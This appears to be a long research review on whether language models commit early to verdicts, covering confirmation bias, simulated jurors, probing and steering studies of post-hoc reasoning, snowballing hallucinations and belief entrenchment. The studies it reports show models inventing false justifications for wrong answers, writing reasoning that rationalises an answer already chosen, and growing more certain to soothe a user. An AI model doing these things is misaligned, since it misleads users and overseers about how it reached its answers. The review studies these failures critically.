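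Most models answered correctly much more often when a new fact supported their current answer than when the fact defeated that answer. When a new fact overturned a conclusion GPT-5.1 had accepted about a default rule, the model gave the right answer only 3.5% of the time. Several models kept the wrong verdict even when they described the evidence correctly. GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the right verdict on only 20.3% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

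These models identified the new fact as evidence against their conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. This differs from the coherence shift in the Quest experiment, where students who favoured Smith came to see the arguments for Quest as weak.

The models' measured confirmation bias may not reflect an attachment to their earlier answers. Sadhu and colleagues measure this bias as accuracy on supporting facts minus accuracy on defeating ones, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would get the maximum score of 1 regardless of its earlier answers. A model could also judge that a fact weakens a conclusion without overturning it. The main comparison can't show what difference the earlier answers made, because they stayed in view throughout.

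When the researchers asked about the new fact's effect before asking for the verdict, rather than after, Gemma-4-31B's rate of correct labels for defeating facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. Giving the verdict first seems to have helped these models describe the evidence, perhaps because answering the first question made the second easier. I'd expect the opposite if the verdict were distorting their view of the evidence.

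Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering cut its bias score on default rules from 0.67 to 0.01. But reasoning doesn't reliably remove the bias, since GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, scored 0.67.

A model's verdict can also conflict with its own reading of the evidence when the first judgment comes from someone else. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gives the example of an AI judge that had to decide whether another system had moved a database correctly. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived both with and without a false note from an earlier "expert" screening, but it failed the system when the note was included.

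### Do simulated jurors form sticky impressions?

Cho-Ying Wu's *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) makes a more direct comparison with human jurors. Wu had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer checked that they were plausible and open to argument. Each model played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and politics, and chose a verdict from a list of possible charges, both with and without a statement from the defendant. A legal expert had scored each charge for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

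The statement did not change severity in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. Wu compares this to studies in which most jurors kept the view they had formed after the opening remarks, and concludes that the models have "sticky early impressions".

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the models gave their verdicts with and without the statement in response to separate prompts. The simulated juror was never shown its earlier verdict, so it had no first impression to stick to. The figures measure how often a statement changes the outcome. The lawyer was told to flag any statement that introduced decisive new facts, so the remaining statements mostly expressed remorse, appealed for sympathy, or gave the defendant's own interpretation of events. Changed verdicts should therefore be uncommon, since a fair-minded juror would often reach the same verdict after hearing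 such a statement.

Some of the changes may be due to random variation rather than the statements. In GPT-5.5, severity went down in 8.8% of comparisons and up in 9.0%, roughly the balance random variation would produce. Asking each model for the same verdict twice, with no statement either time, would show how much of the change was random.

In the human comparison, twelve people without legal training read 25 of the cases, gave a verdict, read the statement and decided again, with instructions not to go back and change their first answer. Severity stayed the same in 70.2% of their decisions, compared with 62% to 89% for the models on those cases. Unlike the models, these people had already committed to a verdict, so the similar figures can't establish a shared reluctance to change. If anything, the models' results show that severity can stay this stable without an earlier verdict. Wu's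 data would make a good baseline for an experiment that showed each simulated juror its first verdict before the statement.

Early information can dominate a model's judgment even without commitment to an earlier verdict. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), six models judged how urgently patients needed treatment as a conversation with each patient unfolded. Their accuracy soon stopped improving, and they assigned lower probabilities to the correct category as evidence accumulated. The researchers attribute this to the patient's first complaint, which is evidence rather than a verdict by the model.

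*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) comes closer to testing how models judge without their earlier verdict. The researchers took cases in which a model had settled on a wrong diagnosis too early, supplied the missing evidence and left the old diagnosis out of the context. The models then ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of these cases. Measuring how much leaving out the old diagnosis helped would require running the same cases with it included.

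### Ambiguous events and repeated questions

A friend who offers you a concert ticket and then goes back to his phone may be bored with you or just checking the time. In *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 604 short accounts like this, each open to a kind and an unkind reading. They asked eight models about each account four times, without adding any facts about the event. In some versions, the user also mentioned symptoms of depression or social anxiety. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, classified every explanation as possible, likely, or highly certain. On a sample, its labels agreed well with those of two psychologists.

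Fong and colleagues report that the models became more certain over the conversation. The table shows the averages for users who mentioned no symptoms. The last column gives a single score based on the labels, from 1 (every explanation merely possible) to 3 (every one highly certain).

| What the user asks | Possible | Likely | Highly certain | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List as many plausible explanations as you can | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
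| I keep replaying this; what do you think explains it? | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% | 1.48 |
| I still feel unsettled; what do you think explains it? | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 1.28 |
| I need a clear answer; what do you think explains it? | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% | 1.44 |

Most of the increase came at the second question, when the user stopped asking for a list and asked what the model thought. The natural response to that is to name a favourite explanation. The score then fell, and it ended slightly below its level at the second question, even after the user asked for a clear answer. On average, the share of highly certain explanations was almost the same at the end as at the beginning, but it rose from 2.5% to 18.3% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 7.2% to 14.4% in Nemotron-3-Super, and fell in the other six models.

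In a better comparison from the study, the models received the last request without the earlier conversation, and they were less certain than after the full dialogue. So the dialogue made a difference, but it contained both the model's earlier answers and two messages from a user who couldn't stop thinking about the event. Fong and colleagues favour an explanation based on the user's messages, suggesting that a model may treat repeated questions as a sign that the user is unhappy with uncertainty, and become more decisive and reassuring in response. The added certainty would then come from sycophancy rather than from commitment to the earlier answers.

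The content of the answers fits their explanation. When no symptoms were mentioned, interpretations that reflected well on the user or reassured them rose from 18% to 37% between the first question and the last. Responses that offered emotional support rose from almost none to 66%. The first answer was a list of possibilities, so there was little in it for later answers to be consistent with.

*BayesBench* (2026) gives separate evidence that conversation can have this effect. When models predicted how Reddit users would judge a personal dispute, they favoured the person they were talking to more than when they only observed the same evidence. Researchers could test the two explanations for the ambiguous events by keeping all of the user's messages and blanking out the model's replies. If certainty still rose, the replies would not be the cause.

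### Testing for a coherence shift directly

No published experiment seems to have put a language model through the full sequence Holyoak and Simon used, in which participants rate the arguments, decide, and rate them again. *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (2025) comes close, but its models estimated from people's writing how far those people's preferences, not the models' own, had shifted after choosing between two jobs. *Ask WhAI* (2025) remarks that a model asked to diagnose a patient and then justify its belief "appears to seek coherence", but this is an impression of how its answers read, and the model didn't rate the evidence before and after the diagnosis.

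Copying the human procedure exactly would be a mistake. A model that did everything in one conversation could look back at its first ratings and repeat them, or adjust them to match its verdict because the questions seemed designed to elicit that. Psychologists have had similar trouble with experiments in which people rate some objects, choose between two of them and then rate them again. As *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) explains, having to choose may make people think harder about preferences they already had, and remembering the choice may lead them to give ratings that match it, either of which can look like a change of attitude.

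A test on a language model should collect each rating in a separate copy of the conversation. The dispute should be new, because the Quest case is probably in models' training data. It should involve several independent arguments and be balanced enough that the model sometimes decides for one side and sometimes for the other. As in Holyoak and Simon's second experiment, one background fact would vary at random, such as whether the defendant had a good or bad history. The analysis would focus on ratings of the arguments to which this history is irrelevant.

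| Version | What the model sees before it rates an argument |
|---|---|
| Fresh baseline | The background fact and the argument, with no dispute |
| Case only | The whole dispute, with no request for a verdict |
| Verdict visible | The dispute and the model's own verdict |
| Verdict hidden | The same conversation with the verdict blanked out |
| Verdict planted | The dispute and a verdict chosen at random, placed in the model's turn |
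| Verdict from another source | The same random verdict, credited to the user or another model |
| Neutral question | The dispute and the model's answer to an unrelated question |

The fresh baseline matters because how a model rates an argument can depend on the surrounding text. In one part of *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), most models gave the same arguments widely varying strength ratings depending on the instructions around them. Mentioning a shady defendant might lower a model's rating of any argument beside it, even if there were no case to decide.

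Two numbers would then answer most of the question. Let $\bar r$ be the average rating of an argument, scored so that higher numbers favour the plaintiff. The first number measures what happens while the model reads the case, before anyone asks for a verdict:

$$R = \left(\bar r_{\text{case, bad}} - \bar r_{\text{case, good}}\right) - \left(\bar r_{\text{fresh, bad}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh, good}}\right)$$

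"Bad" and "good" refer to the defendant's history. The second measures the effect of a stated verdict:

$$V = \bar r_{\text{planted for plaintiff}} - \bar r_{\text{planted for defendant}}$$

If $V$ is large and $R$ is close to zero, the model adjusts its view of the arguments to fit a verdict in the text, but not while reading. If $R$ is large and hiding the verdict makes no difference, the result would be much closer to the human one, where most of the shift came before the verdict. It is also plausible that both numbers are close to zero, because some models called a fact damaging and kept their conclusion. That would mean a model can stand by a verdict without changing its view of the evidence.

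The planted verdict avoids the self-selection in the Quest data, while the visible and hidden versions test verdicts that the model reached itself. If the verdict has the same effect when the prompt credits it to another model, the effect isn't due to commitment.

The human effect was a gap of almost three points on an eleven-point scale, and an effect that large in a model would be easy to detect. If a model's ratings of an argument typically varied by one point from run to run, 200 runs of each version would measure the difference between two versions with a standard error of 0.1. But thousands of runs on one lawsuit would measure the effect only for that lawsuit, so it would be better to test dozens of different disputes, including moral ones with no official answer.

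A model that reasons privately may settle on a verdict before it rates anything, even if nobody has asked for one, and putting the rating first in its answer doesn't prevent this. Singh (2026) makes this point about AI judges in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, and tried to enforce the order by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 record the evidence in one call and decide in another, where they saw only that record. The models' agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 percentage points lower than when they did both in one call, so any version of the experiment that asks for a verdict should let the model see the whole case throughout. The experimenter should also switch off each model's private reasoning where possible, and otherwise check whether that reasoning reaches a verdict before the rating.

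## Verdicts reached before the written reasoning

Blanking out a verdict in the context only works if the model has written one. A model that reasons before it answers may settle on a verdict before writing any reasoning. The reasoning would then appear to lead to the verdict, even though the model wrote it to support an answer it had already chosen. This is called *post-hoc reasoning*.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

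In 2023, the pattern was easy to see from the outside, because chatbots usually gave the answer first. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions. Some asked whether a number was prime, some whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and some whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 opened with "yes" or "no" 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98% of the time. GPT-4 was right on only 17% of the questions and ChatGPT on 40%, and they justified every wrong answer. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime, for instance, because it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9,685.)

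In a new session, Zhang and colleagues asked each model separately about its false claims, for example whether 13 divides 9,677. GPT-4 rejected 87% of them and ChatGPT 67%. The researchers call it *snowballing* when a model makes an early mistake and then supports it with others it would not otherwise have made.

This check is weaker for the prime numbers. A model that wrongly said a number wasn't prime had answered "no", and "no" was also the right answer to the follow-up about the factor, so a model that simply tended to say "no" would also pass. But on the senators and flights, the models wrongly said "yes" at first and then "no" to the follow-up, which such a tendency can't explain.

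The researchers attribute the errors to the model having to produce its opening "yes" or "no" in a single step, when checking whether a number is prime takes many. Once the model has written "no", a made-up factor fits the text better than a retraction does. When they added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the errors about senators disappeared, and the error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors involved snowballing, because a mistake in an early step could have the same effect as a wrong opening word.

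Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they reply, so a model no longer has to decide a hard question in the first word of its answer. Because the answer now appears after the reasoning, researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether it still settles on one before the reasoning is written.

### Probes and steering

At each step, a language model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called its internal activity. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a piece of information from those numbers, such as the answer the model will give. *Steering* means changing the numbers along a chosen direction to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

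Suppose the activity consisted of just two numbers, and the model had to decide whether to use a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Just before the reasoning starts, the numbers average (3, 1) for requests where the model goes on to use the tool and (1, 2) for requests where it doesn't. The difference between these averages is $v = (2, -1)$, and the point halfway between them is $m = (2, 1.5)$. For a new request with activity $x = (2.5, 1)$, a simple probe computes

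$$(x - m)\cdot v = (0.5)(2) + (-0.5)(-1) = 1.5$$

The result is positive, so the probe predicts that the model will use the tool. To steer the model away from the tool, the researcher subtracts $v$, which moves the activity to (0.5, 2) and the probe's score to −3.5. If the model then replies without the tool, activity along this direction can influence the decision. If it still uses the tool, the activity may only be correlated with the decision.

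Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUC. In this example, the AUC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random request that led to tool use than to a random request that didn't. Guessing would produce an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe would reach 1.

### Steering a decision to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to use a tool. Before the models had written any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.95 in three of them. The probes did worse shortly after the reasoning began, but were nearly perfect by its end. The early prediction matched the final one over 80% of the time.

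The researchers then steered the models on requests they had not used to build the probes. They report that steering changed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test. The table shows the results at the strongest setting with reasoning switched on.

| Model | Test | Stopped using the tool when steered away | Started using the tool when steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
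| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along an unrelated direction of similar strength changed no decisions.

In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replies that it can't play music. Under steering, it generates reasoning that includes the same problem but concludes that, since the user may want the song, the right action is to set the volume to 100.

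Two other models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified how the reasoning had changed. When steering made Qwen3-4B use a tool on the When2Call test, the two judges agreed on the type of change in 58 cases. In 53 of them, the model mainly invented facts, settings or wishes that the user hadn't expressed, and in the other five it noticed an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering made the model decide against using the tool, the main change was long hesitation in 18 of the 27 cases on which the judges agreed. So the model often rationalised its changed decision, particularly when it had to justify doing something, but sometimes it wavered instead.

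These results don't establish that the decision present at the start caused the final one. Esakkiraja and colleagues took their steering direction from activity before the reasoning, but they applied it to the prompt and to everything the model wrote, including the decision itself. Steering also changed more of Qwen3-4B's decisions with reasoning on than off: 62% compared with 29% when they steered it towards calling a tool on When2Call. If the decision were already fixed and the reasoning didn't affect it, switching the reasoning off should have made little difference. The steering may have worked partly by changing the reasoning, or it may have had more effect because there was more text to steer.

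### Simple moral judgments

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which follow instructions but have no special training in long reasoning. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion fitted some premises, whether a statement about sport was plausible and, in a moral task, whether an action was acceptable. The probes read the models' activity just after "Let's think step by step:", before the models had written any reasoning.

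Where the models had answered correctly, the researchers also replaced the reasoning with either three dots or a version edited to imply the opposite answer. Each range in the table covers the five models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed, dots | Answers changed, misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
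| Acceptable actions | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

On the moral task, the models' answers could be predicted almost perfectly before they wrote any reasoning, and the answers hardly ever depended on that reasoning. But the models were judging short phrases such as "keeping things clean", which most people could also judge without reasoning. Answers were hardest to predict on logical deduction, where written reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, while it brought no gain on the moral task.

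In the anachronism results, removing the reasoning rarely changed the models' answers, but misleading reasoning changed more than half of them in every model. This shows that a model can have an answer before it writes its reasoning and still change it. The researchers describe such an answer as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasons can overturn it.

Steering changed answers more often than equally strong pushes in random directions did. One example resembles a coherence shift. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had judged "telling on people" to be inappropriate, but when the researchers steered it towards "yes", it equated telling on people with whistleblowing, which it called commendable. In other cases, a steered model kept its premises but drew a conclusion that contradicted them. For example, Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they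 were the cheapest.

Such clear examples were in the minority. In a random sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering, another model judged that 47 used false premises that supported the conclusion, 40 used true premises that didn't support it, and 108 used false premises that didn't support it. Some of the reasoning was close to gibberish. Strong steering therefore often damaged the reasoning instead of redirecting it.

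Cox and colleagues had little success with a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Except on anachronisms, probes predicted its answers considerably less well than those of the other models, and steering changed hardly more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. They suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer in the written reasoning and depend on it more. The model's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of its parts for each word, may also be a cause. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their own steering experiments because they thought this design needed a different technique. They successfully steered two other reasoning models, so training a model to reason doesn't by itself prevent steering from working.

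Cox and colleagues suggest that the probes detect general concepts, such as "implausible" or "anachronistic", that settle the answer to a particular question. They think a model is unlikely to have a separate internal signal for "my answer is yes". When they translated one probe's direction into vocabulary, the closest words included "impossible". A moral probe might similarly detect that an action is cruel. In an easy case, that is enough to predict the verdict. In a dilemma, cruelty may be only one of several considerations, and a model can represent it without having reached a verdict.

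### A decision that formed late

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found that probes could not read a model's decision before it wrote its reasoning. The model, Qwen3-8B, followed a conversation among several people and decided whether to speak, for example to correct a false claim, or stay silent. Mendi and Bent compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation, because a decision may be predictable from the prompt even if the model hasn't made it yet.

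| What the prediction used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words of the conversation only | 0.63 |
| Activity before the reasoning | 0.66 |
| Activity up to three quarters of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| Activity at the end of the reasoning | 0.98 |

For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the model's activity predicted the decision little better than the conversation did. In a version of Qwen3-8B trained to decide without reasoning, activity before the answer predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.997, so the method could detect an early decision when there was one.

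The jump at the end is less informative than the flat stretch before it, because by the end the reasoning may have stated its conclusion and the probe could be detecting it in the text. The study is also small, with 196 examples in this analysis, and the result depended on the kind of text. The main tests used three-line conversations. With full conversations, the model's activity before the reasoning did give some information beyond the words, though much less than at the end.

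Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered, by comparing the first half of the model's own reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Deleting the reasoning would have been misleading, because without it the untrained model spoke up at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. The real reasoning brought decisions closer than the filler did to those the model made after its full reasoning. The effect was modest but statistically reliable.

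A probe could detect early what the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition. It identified the right one of five categories 51% of the time before the reasoning and 34% at the end, compared with 29% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Qwen3-8B seems to have represented the kind of situation first and the decision later, much as one would expect if early probes detect concepts.

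The difficulty of the task may explain much of the disagreement between these studies. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It compared how soon a probe could predict the final answer with how soon another model could do so from the written reasoning. On general-knowledge questions, the probe predicted the answer much earlier, so the models were writing out deliberation after their answer was already predictable. On hard science questions, the two methods' predictions of DeepSeek-R1's answer improved at almost the same rate. For GPT-OSS 120B, the probe still had a lead on those questions, but a smaller one.

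Simple linear probes failed in this study, perhaps because they had to work at any point in the reasoning, whereas the other studies trained a separate probe for each position. Boppana and colleagues succeeded with probes that combine activity from many words, so when a probe fails to find a decision, the model may still have made one.

Backtracking and sudden realisations in the reasoning also occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially, so a model that wrote "wait" was generally not just performing doubt. A contested moral dilemma may be more like the hard science questions than like "keeping things clean". If so, the model would reach its verdict gradually.

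### Leanings and decisions

Being able to predict what a model will do with a probe doesn't show that the model has already decided. A lawyer can sometimes guess from the case file how a judge will rule before the judge has decided. Showing that a model has decided requires a further test, such as whether contrary reasons can still change its answer. The dispute over when the Quest students had decided involved the same ambiguity between a predictable decision and one already made.

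Esakkiraja and colleagues found that early and late predictions agreed over 80% of the time, which is consistent with either view. Always guessing the more common of two outcomes would be right at least half the time. Up to a fifth of the early predictions didn't match the later ones, and some of those mismatches may be probe errors, while others may be cases where the model's decision changed.

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, gives a small example of a model leaning towards one answer and then giving another. A user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is "drive", because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in ten, nine of them with reasoning switched on. Jo examined six of those ten runs using a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal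 activity. In five of the six, the second model predicted "walk" just before Qwen3-8B recommended driving.

Jo tentatively suggests that walking is the default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But because the prediction was wrong at the last possible moment, the second model may have detected a tendency toward the obvious answer rather than a decision. Its answers also depended on how the question was worded. Even when given activity from the recommendation itself, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs when asked "walk or drive" but in only 2 of 16 when asked what answer was coming.

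An early answer is not always a defect. Cox and colleagues point out that a confident, correct model gains little by working everything out again. But when the early answer is wrong, the model may invent support for it.

### Early commitment in moral reasoning

Researchers can look for early verdicts in the reasoning that models write about everyday moral conflicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Three reasoning models judged 1,200 original and altered posts under three prompt formats, producing 9,831 pieces of written reasoning.

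The researchers define *early commitment* as leaning towards a verdict in the first third of the analysis, before weighing both sides evenly. An opening summary of the story doesn't count as part of the analysis. A model can commit early without naming a verdict, for example by calling one person "selfish" at the start or asking "Why would he do that?" in a way that assumes blame. A confident verdict doesn't count as early commitment if the model considers both sides first.

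Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, applied this definition and found early commitment in 58.3% of the 9,819 pieces it labelled. To check these labels, people read the first third of the analysis in 99 cases and made the same judgment. They agreed with Gemini 87% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.71:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} \approx \frac{0.87 - 0.55}{1 - 0.55} \approx 0.71$$

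The label is therefore reasonably reliable. Gemini saw the full reasoning and the final verdict, which could have biased it. Knowing that a model ended up blaming the husband makes it easier to find an early sentence that leans that way. The people didn't see the rest of the reasoning, so their agreement with Gemini suggests that this bias was not a large problem.

The figure also depends on where the analysis starts. The researchers searched for the first words that took a stance and found them in the first 15% of the whole text in only 8.9% of cases. When they left out the summary and searched the first third of the analysis, the figure was 58.2%. So the models often retold the story at length, then took a side soon after they began to judge it.

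The study's only evidence on whether early commitment makes verdicts unstable is an indirect comparison between the three models. The flip rate in the table is how often a model's verdict changed when the researchers altered the post, for example by adding a trivial detail or retelling it in the third person.

| Model | Early commitment | Flip rate | Same verdict under all three prompt formats |
|---|---|---|---|
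| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 51.2% | 18.3% | 69.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.1% | 18.7% | 61.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.4% | 22.9% | 64.0% |

QwQ-32B committed early most often and had the highest flip rate, but DeepSeek-R1 was less consistent across prompt formats. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, especially when the two measures of stability rank them differently. A better analysis would compare reasoning with and without early commitment within each model, on dilemmas of similar difficulty.

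Van Nuenen and Sachdeva relate the stability of verdicts to *verification*, in which a model tests its own judgment, for instance by making the best case for the person it is about to blame. Verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time when verification occurred under all three prompt formats, and 76.2% of the time when it never occurred. They reasonably suggest that ambiguous dilemmas prompt more checking and also produce less stable verdicts, so the checking may not cause the instability.

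One of the study's arguments for this is that when one model verified its judgment of a dilemma, the others did so 85.2% of the time. But the study gives two overall verification rates, 45.8% in the main text and 85.6% in an appendix. If the appendix figure is right, 85.2% is no more than one would expect by chance.

The order of verdict and explanation also mattered. When four models without extended reasoning judged 100 unaltered posts, 22.8% of their verdicts changed if they had to explain first instead of giving the verdict first. Verdicts varied across three repeats of the same prompt in about 8% of cases. However, moving the instructions to another part of the prompt, without changing the order of the reply, changed almost as many verdicts (22.5%). The models may therefore just be sensitive to how the request is laid out, rather than committed to a verdict by stating it first.

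Extended reasoning made little difference to how stable the verdicts were. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three formats 69.2% of the time with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek-R1 did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for the version of DeepSeek without extended reasoning. This could be because the models commit to a verdict before they write out their reasoning, or because the dilemmas have no clear answer.

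A model's moral reasoning can also fail to match its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. Some models gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers considered typical of lower stages. This is weak evidence that the justifications had no bearing on the choices, because Kohlberg's stages describe why someone makes a choice, and people at the same stage can choose differently.

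Other evidence suggests that moral reasoning can affect what a model does. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examined cases in which models acted against their own moral judgment, including some in which they had an incentive to do so. Asking Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3 to think about what was at stake before acting moved their choices back towards that judgment more than an equally long task with no moral content did. In one check, the researchers forced a decision after 512 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning and again after 2,048. The two decisions matched in 12 of 16 scenarios.

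## Drift toward the starting opinion during reasoning

A model can keep the same answer throughout a long chain of reasoning while becoming steadily surer of it. That is reasonable if the reasoning turns up good support, but it is hard to tell from a single case whether it has. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) looked across many cases to see whether a model's starting beliefs predict which way its beliefs will move. They were looking for *belief entrenchment*, their term for a systematic tendency for beliefs to move further in the direction they already leaned.

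### The martingale property

Suppose you think there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and are about to check the forecast. You can expect the forecast to change your estimate, but you can't expect it to raise it on average. If you did, your estimate should already be higher. A rise can still be more likely than a fall, as long as the fall would be large enough to balance it. For example, if your estimate has a three-in-four chance of rising to 80% and a one-in-four chance of falling to 40%, the average is still 70%.

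Statisticians call this the *martingale property*. If $b_{\text{prior}}$ is the present belief and $\Delta b$ is the coming change, then for every starting value $p$,

$$E[\Delta b \mid b_{\text{prior}} = p] = 0$$

The rule applies to thinking as well as to new evidence. If someone knows that an hour of thinking always makes them more confident in their first opinion, they should either be more confident now or trust that hour of thinking less.

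To test the property, He and colleagues fit a straight line to many belief changes:

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 \cdot b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \varepsilon$$

The slope $\beta_1$ is the *Martingale Score*, and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The table shows three imaginary reasoners who start with the same beliefs about three questions.

| Belief before | Entrenching | No pattern | Moderating |
|---|---|---|---|
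| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| **Slope** | **+0.2** | **0** | **−0.2** |

The slope can't detect every violation. A reasoner who always ends up 0.05 higher has a slope of zero, even though the change is predictable. A positive slope also doesn't guarantee that beliefs moved further in the direction they already leaned. If beliefs of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 fall to 0.52, 0.64 and 0.76, the slope is +0.2, yet all three have moved towards neutral. The published scores don't include the intercept, $\beta_0$, which would help to rule this out.

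### Forecasts, opinions and paper reviews

He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on three kinds of question. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, two websites where people predict events. The value-laden questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For the third kind, the model decided whether an AI conference should accept a paper, based on its abstract and reviews.

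The model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. Some runs had no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the question). Others used either a *critical-thinking* prompt, which told the model that it might be wrong, or a *prior-conforming* prompt, which told it to argue only for its existing belief. GPT-4o was the judge and recorded a probability for each step of the reasoning.

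The table gives the slopes per step without a system prompt.

| Model | Forecasting, step by step | ChangeMyView, step by step | Papers, step by step | Forecasting, debate | ChangeMyView, debate | Papers, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 | −0.044 | 0.094 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.056 | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 | −0.093 | 0.074 | 0.134 |
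| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 | −0.020 | 0.097 | 0.088 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.117 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.175 |

Across all three prompts, 51 of the 54 step-by-step slopes were positive. A slope of 0.1 means a belief starting at 0.8 rises 0.04 more in one step than a belief starting at 0.4. This difference is small but can accumulate over several steps. If a slope of 0.037, the average for forecasting, applied at every step, the gap between two beliefs would widen by 44% over ten steps.

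Step-by-step slopes were higher on ChangeMyView than on forecasting for every model and prompt. This is worrying for moral questions, where nobody can check the final answer against an outcome.

Debate had mixed effects. On forecasting questions, 12 of the 18 debate slopes were negative, and none differed significantly from zero. On paper reviews, all 18 were positive and averaged 0.143, compared with 0.057 for step-by-step reasoning. He and colleagues conclude from a regression that debate reduces entrenchment, but their scores for paper reviews are inconsistent with this conclusion. The comparison between debate and step-by-step reasoning is also rough, because one debate turn may contain far more text than one reasoning step.

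The prompts help check the score, because a model told to argue only for its existing belief should have a steep positive slope. These are the averages over the six models for step-by-step reasoning.

| System prompt | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Critical-thinking | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Prior-conforming | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

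The score passes this check on forecasting, barely passes on ChangeMyView and fails on paper reviews. All three negative step-by-step slopes came from paper reviews with the prior-conforming prompt, and two were statistically significant.

The averages that He and colleagues report hide this failure because they seem to count negative slopes as positive. Their average of 0.086 for step-by-step paper reviews matches the published slopes only if the minus signs are ignored, and it falls to 0.057 when they are kept. Keeping the signs also lowers the average from 0.082 to 0.064 for the prior-conforming prompt, from 0.075 to 0.070 for no prompt, and from 0.072 to 0.066 for the critical-thinking prompt. The prior-conforming prompt, which was designed to cause entrenchment, then has the lowest average of the three conditions.

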